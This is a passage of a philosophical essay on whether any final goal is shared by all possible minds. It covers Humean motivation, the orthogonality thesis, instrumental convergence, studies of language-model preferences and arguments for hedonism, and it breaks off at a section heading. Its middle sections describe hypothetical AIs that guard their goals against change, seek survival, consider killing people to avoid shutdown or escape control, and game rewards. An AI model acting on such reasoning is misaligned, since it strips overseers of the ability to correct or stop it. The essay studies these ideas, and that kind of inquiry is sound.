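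Pigden grants that a person might conceivably act on a belief without a desire for the end. Someone who really wants to whistle is also disposed to take out the chewing gum that prevents it, but we can imagine a person who does one thing because it leads to an end and is not disposed to do anything else for that end. This would be very odd. Nagel also needs to show that selfish people are making a mistake, and this case would not show that. But the failure of Nagel's argument does not prove the Humean theory.

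John McDowell goes further in the same direction as Nagel. He holds that nobody can see a situation as a virtuous person does and yet see no reason to act as virtue requires. Pigden can find no argument for this position apart from Nagel's. If the mantis could describe and predict everything that a virtuous person notices, a Humean would say that she lacks only a feeling, while McDowell would have to say that her indifference is a sign that she does not fully understand.

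### What a failure to be moved can prove

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, separates two doubts that Hume's followers tend to conflate. Content skepticism is doubt that reason gives any guidance on what to do. Motivational skepticism is doubt that reason could move anyone to do it. She argues that motivational skepticism always rests on content skepticism.

Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* explains Korsgaard's argument. Korsgaard agrees with Humeans that reasons must be able to motivate people, but says they need only motivate rational people. Rage, grief or illness can stop a person from taking even an obvious means to something he wants. She also imagines a being that could work out the means to its ends without being motivated to take them. So even reasoning about means motivates only those disposed to respond to it. If reason also required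 certain ends, someone indifferent to them might be irrational, and his indifference would not be evidence against the requirement.

Korsgaard thinks that Hume cannot explain why it is irrational to ignore the means to one's end, since he would say that a person who does so never really wanted the end, or wanted something else more. In reply, *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* distinguishes a desire's lasting strength from its force at a given moment. The smell of a cake may give the desire to eat it more force than its strength warrants, so that a dieter acts against what he wants more. A Humean can call that irrational, although the standard still comes from the dieter's own desires.

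Russell objects that Korsgaard explains why reasons sometimes fail to move people but not how they ever succeed. Dampness may explain why a flame failed to light something, but we can also ask how flames light anything. Korsgaard replies that we need no special mechanism to explain why rational people believe the conclusion of a good argument. Russell thinks the comparison fails because a belief does not have to set a body in motion.

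Humeans do not face this difficulty, because on their theory a person has a reason only if some desire already supplies the motive. *What's special about humeanism* (Hubin, 1999) defends this link between reasons and motivation as a distinctive attraction of such theories. Russell's objection is fair, but the lack of an explanation does not show that reason cannot move people by itself.

Korsgaard's argument is conditional and does not identify any end that reason requires. But if it works, it limits what anyone can prove by describing a possible mind. A clever mind indifferent to friendship would show that knowledge and skill at reasoning about means do not guarantee an interest in friendship. We could show that this mind was also fully rational only if we already knew that reason does not require such an interest.

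## Whether any level of intelligence can have any final goal

The argument from possible minds requires examples of minds that understand a great deal but lack the goals humans admire. The best-known source of such examples is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) stated with artificial minds in view in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence and final goals on perpendicular ("orthogonal") axes, where nearly every point is a possible agent. A brilliant mind might want nothing except to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. Writers on AI call a mind with the last goal a paperclip maximizer.

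Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think certain goals are irrational however well a person pursues them. Parfit's example is indifference to one's own pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no side on whether such goals are irrational, but someone who has one could still be excellent at predicting and planning.

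He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong excludes all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, along with goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what it wanted. Armstrong does not exclude impossible goals, since a mind could want to disprove a basic law of logic and try to do so, as mathematicians have occasionally done.

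Premise (1), that no final goal is shared by all possible minds, is much weaker than this thesis. Suppose that one possible mind understands everything and wants only to make paperclips, while another understands everything and wants only to count sand. These two minds share no final goal, so the premise holds even if many other combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. But both minds must *understand* the things they do not want, and skill at prediction and planning may not be enough for that understanding.

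### If Hume is wrong about motivation

The thesis is easiest to defend if beliefs never move anyone without a desire, as the Humean theory of motivation holds. A mind could then learn every truth there is, including truths about what is good, without gaining a new goal. Bostrom gives three reasons why the thesis could survive even if the Humean theory is false:

- A mind might have desires so strong that they override whatever its beliefs move it to do.
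- A mind might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Someone might build a powerful planning system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

These reasons suit Bostrom's purpose, which is to work out what powerful systems might do, but they give less support to premise (1). If believing that friendship is good moves every mind that believes it, then a paperclip maximizer with this belief is drawn to friendship at least a little, even if its desire for paperclips always wins, so it is no longer a clear case of a mind without that goal. The second reason describes a mind that lacks a belief, which a critic can call a gap in its understanding. The third describes a system that may not understand anything. So anyone relying on premise (1) must either defend the Humean theory or show in some other way that a mind could know everything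 about friendship and not want it.

### Constructing minds with unusual goals

Armstrong's simplest argument concerns a planner that picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose it can open a factory or a clinic. It predicts that the factory would make a million paperclips and cure nobody, and that the clinic would cure a thousand people and make no paperclips. If its utility function counts cures, it opens the clinic. If an engineer replaces that function with one that counts paperclips, it opens the factory. Its predictions are the same in both cases, and it is just as good at achieving its goal.

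Armstrong calls the thesis trivially true for planners of this kind. But humans and neural networks have no separate utility function for an engineer to replace, so he needs other arguments for them. One argument is that human goals vary enormously, from those of saints to those of serial killers, so if people can build an AI as capable as a human, they can probably build one with any goal that some human has had.

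Another argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that collects as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. No computer could run it, but Armstrong thinks a being with such powers could design a realistic agent that shared its goal if it wanted to. Anyone who says that no efficient agent could have a certain goal must deny this. They must also hold that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive would fail to build such an agent, and that no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. He also says that they follow from the critic's original claim, so they show what that claim implies but aren't independent evidence against it.

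In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines aliens offering people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out which policies lead to more paperclips. They would also remember to eat and do research, since both would help. Yudkowsky argues that a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way.

Yudkowsky's conclusion has a weak form, that a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake is possible, and a strong form, that such a mind need not be especially complicated or defective. He says the strong form would be false if, for example, a mind could have this goal only by failing to notice how pointless paperclips are. People who make paperclips for money do not need to fail to notice this, because they have a reason for making them. His example shows that a mind with this final goal could do the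 planning, but it does not by itself rule out other obstacles that come with having the goal.

This kind of reasoning may prove too much. The space of possible minds presumably includes some that believe 2 + 2 = 5, and nobody concludes from this that arithmetic is a matter of taste. Yudkowsky replies that minds that get their sums wrong are at a disadvantage in almost everything they do, whereas a paperclip maximizer could do physics as well as anyone, because physics helps with making paperclips. A moral realist can accept that this difference is real. If there are truths about what is worth wanting, a mind may be able to ignore them without making worse predictions. Yudkowsky agrees that the thesis leaves this possibility open. On his account, a paperclip maximizer never considers what is good, so it does not disagree with human beings about it, and nobody could learn by watching it whether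 human lives are worth more than paperclips.

All these arguments are about what could exist, not what is likely. Yudkowsky takes the thesis to mean that for each goal, at least one possible agent has it, and he grants that a particular design might suit only some goals. Bostrom adds that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent system the goal one wants. Nor does it imply that most intelligent minds would want strange things, or that anyone will ever build one that does.

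Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned even the claim about possibility. In the comments on Yudkowsky's article, he objected that 99 percent confidence in it was far too high. He gave some weight to the idea that powerful systems of a realistic size could keep only certain goals after reflecting on them. If so, he thought human values were much more likely than making paperclips to be among the goals they could not keep.

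### Means that most minds share

A paperclip maximizer and a sand-counter have no final goal in common, but they might behave alike for a long time. Each would be better able to achieve its goal if it stayed in existence, became more intelligent, improved its technology and controlled more resources. Minds with a wide range of final goals therefore have reason to pursue many of the same means, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

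He also includes keeping one's present final goals. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he expects he would then commit murders, which he now thinks are bad. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to become kind because it would then make fewer paperclips.

Instrumental convergence can make even modest goals dangerous. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had a downside that it cared about.

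A mind can seek survival or power without having either as a final goal. A paperclip maximizer wants to survive only because it expects to make more paperclips that way, and it would melt itself down if that made more. Survival is only a means for it, as health is for Hume's man. Sharing a means can also turn minds into enemies. Two minds that each want all the iron on Earth will fight over it because both find it useful.

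The means are not universal either, and Bostrom claims only that they suit a wide range of goals and situations. He mentions the sea squirt larva as an exception to the usefulness of intelligence. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

People sometimes come to value a means for its own sake, as a miser values money. If every mind came to value survival this way, survival would be a shared final goal. But Bostrom's argument doesn't imply that they would, and a paperclip maximizer would have reason to prevent this change in itself, because it might then one day choose survival over paperclips.

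### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for intelligence as Bostrom defines it. They object to its use in arguments that AI is dangerous because it may surpass human beings, escape their control, and might then have any goal. A mind that surpassed human beings in nearly every field would need *general* intelligence, which Müller and Cannon think includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

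Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a system suppose it could realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and even conclude that it should kill everyone to improve its chances. Yet they suppose it could not conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit is arbitrary.

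In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that a mind can consider a thought without accepting it. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone is bad. But greater intelligence does not make a mind accept more thoughts; for example, it makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", then killing everyone may not be bad, and the system will recognize this. The system can also agree that killing everyone is bad in some other sense, such as "causing suffering", and still do it because it does not care about suffering.

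Such a system could also reflect on its goal, but Häggström argues that it would have to judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer that wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why it could not look beyond this narrow view and recognize that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that a system that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He admits that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal such as making paperclips.

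Unlike Häggström's paperclip maximizer, people often seem to change what they care about without asking whether the change will serve their old goals. Häggström suspects that this is because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. Müller and Cannon see it as part of general intelligence. But even if they are right about people, this shows only that *some* intelligent minds revise their goals on reflection. To refute the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence, they would have to show that every generally intelligent mind would do so, and that none would still want paperclips afterward. They reasonably make a weaker claim, that the thesis needs substantial new arguments if it is to cover general intelligence.

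### Whether very intelligent minds would follow moral truth

If there are moral truths, one might expect a mind much more intelligent than any human being to discover them and act on them. Häggström thinks this is possible but demanding. He calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because it requires three contested claims to be true together:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent mind can find out what it is.
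3. Any sufficiently intelligent mind that knows what it is must act on it.

The third claim is much stronger than ordinary motivational internalism, which holds only that moral judgments bring some motivation, and even that is disputed. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics in which about 65 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism, but only about 41 percent favored internalism, while 45 percent favored externalism. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so combining realism with internalism is probably less popular than the separate figures suggest.

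In the main reply, Dung grants a strong form of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. If a superintelligent machine said that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would have to say that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgment. Internalists already say this about human amoralists, who may write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice while feeling no inclination to follow it. On this view, such people use moral words without meaning them, or lack the concepts. But internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, so it gives internalists no reason to deny that such a machine could exist.

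This reply works as a defense of the orthogonality thesis, but it creates a problem for premise (1). If the machine lacks moral concepts, it does not fully understand morality, so it is not an example of a mind that fully understands something good and fails to pursue it. Whether the machine supports premise (1) therefore depends on the same question on which Humeans and McDowell disagree in the case of the Martian mantis.

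Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's more modest proposal that sensitivity to moral considerations and the ability to learn about the world may develop together. Part of Railton's evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. If he is right, most superintelligent minds might be good at moral thinking. Dung answers that a mind can be good at moral thinking without caring about its conclusions. Railton's claim is also about how minds normally develop, so it allows for exceptions, which are all that premise (1) requires.

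### When a mind has reason to change its goal

Gandhi refuses the pill because he has nothing to gain from taking it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe situations in which a mind would gain by changing its own final goal. Suppose that Alice can help a paperclip maximizer make 10 paperclips, and it promises her 3 of them in return. Once she has helped, it would have more paperclips if it broke the promise. Alice foresees this and does not help, so the maximizer gets none. If it could visibly rewrite its utility function so that it hated to break promises, she would help and it would end up with 7, which is a better result even by the standard of its old goal. This works only if the system cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly see what it wants.

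In a more extreme example from Häggström, a stronger AI threatens to smash a paperclip maximizer, and every paperclip it comes across, unless the maximizer adopts the preservation of ecosystems as its goal. If the maximizer agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of a hundred million billion paperclips. The maximizer works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it promptly gives up its original goal.

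Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version says that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in any environment. The weak version says that almost any combination is possible in at least one environment. Their examples count only against the strong version. A mind far more powerful than everything around it would not need to bargain, so it could keep its goal. A mind with a few powerful neighbors would probably change its goal somewhat. Where many equally powerful minds compete and can barely survive, Miller and colleagues expect the survivors to end up with almost the same utility function, one that helps them influence each other.

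Premise (1) requires only the weak version, because a mind with no rivals is still a possible mind. In the competitive case, the survivors would all want nearly the same thing only because minds with other goals had lost, which illustrates why a shared goal would not have to be good in itself.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström that one could picture a mind's changing goals as a path that may come to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a path could come to rest at almost any goal. If Häggström's three claims about morality are true, there is only one resting place. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, in which case the orthogonality thesis would be false, but premise (1) could still be true as long as no single goal was present at all of them.

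### Whether intelligence depends on values

Armstrong's planner predicts outcomes in one step and scores them in another. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that no intelligence could work this way in the real world. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real situations allow far more. A mind that tried to work out every consequence before asking which ones mattered would never act, so any mind that acts needs some way to pick out what is relevant.

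Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because evolution developed knowledge and values together, as both help organisms to survive. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, the taste is both an unpleasant experience and an implicit prediction that the berry may be poisonous. He thinks that language models, the systems behind chatbots, similarly absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from human writing which words plausibly come next. If someone asked such a model to design a system for maximizing paperclip production, he says, it would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

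Heylighen is right that no mind can examine every possibility. But which facts are relevant depends on the goal, and a mind could learn which facts tend to matter for making paperclips. Chess programs don't examine 10^88 sequences either, yet they play far better than any human by concentrating on moves likely to help them win. Heylighen would answer that such shortcuts work only in narrow fields, and that an open world calls for many values that limit one another. This may be a good reason to doubt that a mind with a single simple goal would be very capable. But it does not show which values a capable mind must have, and such a mind could have hundreds of values without sharing any of ours.

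His argument is strongest for minds that evolved, and Bostrom largely agrees with him about those. Bostrom says it would not be surprising if intelligent aliens cared about food, injury and their offspring, because evolution would have shaped them too. The orthogonality thesis also covers minds that did not evolve.

Most advanced AI systems go through some reinforcement learning, in which designers specify a reward and the system learns to get more of it. This method works with very different rewards, including ones that make no sense as goals. Some systems that were rewarded for their score in a video game learned to collect points by going around in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Dung considers it an open question whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems from almost any reward. If not, having these abilities would limit which goals a system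 could have, though several quite different goals might still be possible.

### Whether language models come to want the same things

Language models allow a limited test of whether more capable systems have more similar preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and used the answers to estimate the utility each model assigned to each outcome. The largest models were very consistent, with a less than 1 percent chance of preferring one outcome to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first.

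The researchers then compared the utilities of every pair of models. Models that did better on a standard test of knowledge had more similar utilities, including models from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is likely because the models learned from much of the same text.

In that study the models mainly stated preferences without having to act on them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between ten kinds of question. Nearly all favored explaining concepts and avoided ethical judgments and product recommendations. The median correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

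In another experiment, each model made 720 choices between work tasks from nine sectors of the economy. The correlations between models were only about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs hardly agreed at all. Stronger models tended to agree with each other, but so did weaker ones. Agreement on work tasks therefore seems to depend on having similar abilities and does not simply grow with ability.

Neither study is likely to have measured final goals. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models while varying the task in which the choice came up, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Across tasks, the broad ranking of outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. *When Preferences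 Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) adds that the preferences researchers measure need not guide what a model does. Some of these preferences may also be for means, since Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued some outcomes for what they were likely to lead to.

The models have similar designs, they learned from much of the same human writing, and their developers trained most of them to be helpful. So even if the researchers had measured final goals, the models' agreement would be some evidence about what other systems of this kind will prefer, but very weak evidence about all possible minds. The evidence would be stronger if systems that had learned from unrelated data by unrelated methods ended up with the same final goals, since this might mean that intelligence itself leads to those goals. But it would not refute premise (1), since there could still be exceptions.

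## Pleasure and pain as a goal of every mind that feels

If we set aside minds that feel nothing, there is an obvious candidate for a shared final goal. Perhaps every mind that can feel pain wants to be free of it, and every mind that can feel pleasure wants more. People who defend this idea may have any of three claims in mind:

- Every feeling mind dislikes its own pain.
- Every feeling mind has reason to avoid its own pain.
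- Every mind has reason to prevent pain, whoever feels it.

Only the claim about dislike concerns what minds actually want, so only that claim could refute premise (1) when "all minds" means all minds that feel. The other two claims are about reasons, which a mind might have but ignore.

Even if every mind that feels pain disliked it, those minds would have less in common than it seems, because they could have the same kind of goal without wanting the same thing to happen. A burned lion and a burned antelope each want their own pain to stop, but neither need care about the other's.

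### Eudoxus on what all animals pursue

Eudoxus, a Greek astronomer and mathematician of the fourth century BC, held that pleasure is the good. We know his argument mainly from Book X, chapter 2 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Eudoxus saw that all creatures, rational and irrational, seek pleasure. He thought that each creature finds what is good for it, just as it finds its own food. He concluded that what is good for all creatures, and what they all aim at, must be the good.

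Eudoxus also argued that all creatures avoid pain for what it is, so its opposite must be worth choosing. He said that nobody asks a person what his purpose is in enjoying himself, and that any good thing, such as just conduct, becomes more desirable if pleasure comes with it. Aristotle remarks that people believed Eudoxus less because of his arguments than because he was unusually temperate, and so did not seem to be speaking out of a love of pleasure.

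Warren (2009), in *Aristotle on Speusippus on Eudoxus on Pleasure*, points out a gap in Eudoxus's argument that pleasure is the good because all animals pursue it. Squirrels look for nuts and lions hunt antelopes, and Eudoxus does not say that they pursue only pleasure, or that pleasure is the only thing they all pursue. Without some such claim, he has no grounds for calling pleasure *the* good instead of one good among several. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a later commentator, added the missing claim when he reported the argument, saying that animals choose no other good as generally as pleasure.

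Aristotle records a more basic objection, that what all creatures aim at may not be good at all. He calls this nonsense. He says that what everyone believes is true, and that someone who rejects this evidence will hardly have anything more convincing to offer. He grants that the objection might have some force if only irrational animals wanted pleasure, but intelligent creatures want it too. He adds that even the lower animals may have something in them, better than they are themselves, that aims at their proper good. Warren illustrates this with his cat, which cannot work out that it should stay indoors on a rainy night but does so because it enjoys the fire.

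Aristotle therefore agrees that pleasure is a good, but he denies that it is *the* good. One of his reasons comes from Plato, who argued that a pleasant life is better with wisdom than without it, whereas nothing added to the good could make it better.

Speusippus, Plato's nephew, objected to the argument from pain. He said pain could be bad without pleasure being good, because one bad thing can be the opposite of another, and both can be opposed to something that is neither, as the larger is opposed to both the smaller and the equal. Aristotle answered that if pleasure and pain were both bad, people would avoid both, and if neither were bad, they would avoid neither, or both equally. But people avoid pain and choose pleasure.

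This answer again treats what creatures pursue as a guide to what is good. That is reasonable if nature directs animals toward their good, as Aristotle was inclined to think. But evolution could explain the same behavior whether or not pleasure is good in any further sense, just as it could explain why Bostrom's intelligent aliens might care about food and injury. The agreement Eudoxus noticed is also weak evidence about minds that did not evolve.

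### Mill's proof

John Stuart Mill tried to derive value from desire without relying on nature's purposes. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argues that happiness, by which he means pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. He grants that nobody can prove this in the ordinary way. But he compares being desirable with being visible. People's seeing a thing is the only proof that it is visible, and in the same way, he says, their desiring a thing is the only evidence that it is desirable. Each person desires his own happiness, so Mill concludes that happiness is a good.

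The standard objection, made famous by G. E. Moore, is that Mill equivocates. "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" here means "worth desiring", and people can desire things that are not worth desiring. Feldblyum (2024), in *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered*, quotes Anthony Quinton's verdict that the argument has justly received "universal execration".

The best defence is that Mill was talking about evidence, and not about what "desirable" means. Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, sets out the reasoning:

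1. If people desire something, it appears desirable to them.
2. The way things appear is normally some evidence of how they are.
3. So if people desire something, they have some evidence that it is desirable.

On this reading, desiring happiness is like seeing an apple as red. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, emphasizes that the evidence is what the experience presents (that the apple is red, or that happiness is good), not the mere fact that someone had it. Such evidence can mislead, since an apple that looks red may be a white one under a red lamp, and something desired may be worthless.

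Orsi admits that the text fits this reading imperfectly, since Mill compares "desirable" with "visible", not "red". He also thinks the reading does not support Mill's claim that desire is the *only* evidence. If nobody minded people destroying trees for fun, there might still be other evidence that it was undesirable.

According to Feldblyum, Mill thought people should check such evidence by reflecting on an attitude and asking whether something discredits it. For example, someone who thinks little of Justin Bieber's singing may discover that his opinion comes only from jealousy. He then no longer has grounds for it, though Bieber may still be a mediocre singer. If such reflection doesn't discredit the desire for pleasure, people are entitled to believe that pleasure is good, although they might be wrong.

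This answers the charge of equivocation, but it makes the proof depend on who has the desire. If desire is evidence, then the alien who wants only to count grains of sand has evidence that counting sand is desirable. The alien could reflect indefinitely without finding any jealousy to discredit its desire. Mill knew that misers want money for its own sake, and he counted money as part of their happiness. He could say the same about the alien's counting, as long as the alien takes pleasure in it. But if it counts without pleasure, its desire is evidence that something other than happiness is desirable.

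Mill also concludes that because each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. That does not follow as it stands. Winning a race may be good for each runner, but that doesn't mean everyone's winning would be good for the runners as a group. Sayre-McCord suggests it would help to assume that people want pleasure for themselves because they see pleasure as good, and don't value it only as their own. They would then already take their own happiness to be good, not just good for them, and would have the same grounds for thinking other people's happiness is good. Mill assumes that people are like this, but a possible mind might value its pleasure only as its own.

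### Knowing that pain is bad by having it

Some modern philosophers argue that a person in severe pain can tell from the pain itself that it is bad. If so, we can know that pain is bad without counting how many creatures want to avoid it.

In *Hedonic Value* (1998), Rachels says that ethics rests on evidence that people cannot share. Someone who learns of a death from a newspaper can show the newspaper to a friend, but someone who sees an elderly woman speed past in a red sports car can only describe it afterwards. Pain is a more extreme case, since nobody else could have had the evidence even by being there. Even a person who could look inside the sufferer's head would not encounter the pain in the way that makes its badness apparent. But each person can have the same kind of evidence from their own pain. Rachels thinks infants and animals have it too, though they cannot recognize it as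 evidence.

Rachels starts with a cautious conclusion, that severe pain is bad *in some way*. He then argues by analogy that milder unpleasant experiences are also bad and that pleasures are good. He takes nihilism seriously, because physicists can predict what happens without mentioning value and most physical things seem to be "just rearranged dirt", but he finds the evidence from his own pain stronger. Korsgaard thinks that philosophers who write this way are only expressing confidence. Rachels agrees that he is confident, and invites readers to judge from their own experience of intense pain whether the confidence is justified.

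In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu makes a similar case about pleasure. We can reliably learn what an experience is like by looking inward. This is how we learn that sounds have volume, and he thinks it is also how we learn that pleasure is good. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu (2024) replies that there can be objective facts about feelings even though they are subjective, because a "subjective" experience is one inside a mind. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette goes further in a book Sinhababu quotes in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*. She holds that intrinsic goodness and badness "just are felt qualities", and that people get the concept of goodness from feeling good, much as they get the concept of yellow from seeing yellow things.

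The argument is weakest where it moves from how pain feels to what it is worth. Carlsmith, who rejects this whole style of argument in a 2022 essay, first considers the view that the value of pleasure is something over and above the pleasure. On that view, someone could be directly aware of a pleasure without being directly aware of its value. Rawlette avoids this gap by identifying the value with the pleasure. But a skeptic can grant that pain has the quality she calls badness and still ask why that quality gives anyone a reason to do anything. Moore pressed a related question against every attempt to define goodness as pleasure. Rachels claims only that the experience is evidence of value, which a skeptic can doubt but is under some pressure to explain away.

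Sinhababu has another argument, which is aimed at all possible minds:

1. Something is good if and only if it *should* please every possible being that makes moral judgments.
2. Something should please a being if and only if it makes that being's pleasure accurate, as a triangle makes it accurate to see a triangle.
3. Only pleasure makes pleasure accurate for every such being.
4. So something is good if and only if it is pleasure.

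Sinhababu admits that nothing actually pleases all these beings. On his view, an alien delighted by famine is mistaken, and its delight is no evidence that famine isn't bad. He therefore rejects the universality requirement unless "fully understands" includes feeling as one should.

Premise (3) is the hardest to accept. Sinhababu supports it with cases in which a representation is accurate because it resembles its object. A picture should look like what it depicts, and someone who empathizes with a sad friend should feel sad. Likewise, hope is pleasant, so it is accurate when its object is pleasant. But many accurate representations do not resemble their objects, and fear of a tiger isn't more accurate if the tiger is also afraid. Sinhababu answers that resemblance is the simplest natural standard that could be the same for every mind. That is a reason to choose resemblance if there is a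 universal standard, but an error theorist doubts that there is one.

### What makes a pain unpleasant

Whether every feeling mind dislikes its own pain depends partly on what "pain" means. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that a sensation is a pleasure if and only if the person having it wants to be feeling it. If we likewise define pain as a sensation its subject wants not to feel, then every mind that has pain dislikes it by definition. But we cannot infer from this definition which sensations any mind will dislike. A creature that enjoyed being burned would not be an exception, because what it felt would not count as pain.

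If we instead define pain by how it feels, the claim is substantive and could be false. Some possible mind might have exactly the sensation a human gets from a burn and not be bothered by it.

Defining pain by its function, as a signal of damage to the body, does not avoid this dilemma, because Rachels argues that this function does not explain why experiences are unpleasant. Loneliness and boredom are unpleasant without seeming to signal injury, and people associate the nasty taste of mouthwash with a benefit. A brain kept alive in a vat could have awful experiences without any injury at all. A priest may fight his own sexual pleasures because he thinks them sinful, so an unpleasant experience is not simply one that people fight. At most, it is one that by itself makes people want it to end, and that definition faces the same dilemma.

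#### Pain asymbolia

Pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, comes close to pain without dislike. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. When they pricked her palm, she smiled, said that it hurt, and held her hand out further. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six more patients, all with damage to the insula, a fold of the cortex involved in bodily feeling. They could still feel touch and tell sharp from dull, but they did not pull away from painful stimuli, show the normal distress, or react to threatening gestures.

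If what these patients feel is pain, then some minds feel pain without disliking it. The evidence is limited, because there are few such patients and it is hard to know what people mean when they say "it hurts" while smiling. Their indifference to threats also suggests that they may have lost a more general concern about danger to their bodies, not just one part of the experience of pain.

The natural reply is that asymbolia separates the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness, and only the unpleasantness matters. Rachels already treats pains as one kind of unpleasant experience. The claim then becomes that every mind that feels dislikes its *unpleasant* experiences. Asymbolia is not a counterexample to this version, since the patients give no sign of finding the sensation awful.

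But the same dilemma applies to "unpleasant". If an experience is unpleasant because its subject dislikes it, the revised claim is again trivial. If, as Rachels thinks, unpleasantness belongs to the experience itself, we can ask whether a mind could feel something just as awful as agony and not care whether it stopped. Nobody has found a patient like this. It is hard even to imagine one, and a defender of Eudoxus may reasonably take that as evidence of a necessary connection. But the connection still needs an argument, because someone who thinks very strange minds are possible will deny it.

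#### People who seek pain

People who seek pain are a weaker counterexample than they first appear. In his 1979 lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel observes that people who pursue pain usually have a further reason, such as guilt or sexual masochism, whereas people who avoid it need none. A penitent who whips himself is evidence for the universal dislike of pain, because the whipping wouldn't punish him if he didn't mind it.

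Rachels adds that a motive can hide an aversion without removing it. A penitent who dislikes the pain will probably whip himself less vigorously than he otherwise would. Some masochists may simply enjoy a sensation that most people hate. If so, the sensation is not unpleasant for them, and they are a counterexample only if "pain" refers to the sensation. (Even the man Parfit imagined, who does not care about agony on future Tuesdays, hates the agony when Tuesday comes.)

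### From disliking pain to having a reason

Even if every feeling mind dislikes its unpleasant experiences, it takes another premise to conclude that every such mind has *reason* to avoid them. A Humean can supply one: a mind has reason to do what satisfies its desires, and a mind that dislikes a pain wants it to end. On this view, a mind that did not dislike its agony would have no such reason to end it. The same premise also gives the sand-counter a reason to count sand, so pain would be special only in that more minds happen to dislike it than want to count sand.

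Nagel thinks a person in pain wants it to go away "because it's bad", and that wanting it to go away is not what makes it bad. Someone who denied that pain had any objectively recognizable disvalue would have to say that nobody has a reason not to put his hand on a hot stove. Nagel finds this unbelievable, though he grants that it is not contradictory. If he is right, even a mind indifferent to its own agony might have reason to end it, provided the badness lies in how the agony feels.

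### From one's own pain to anyone's

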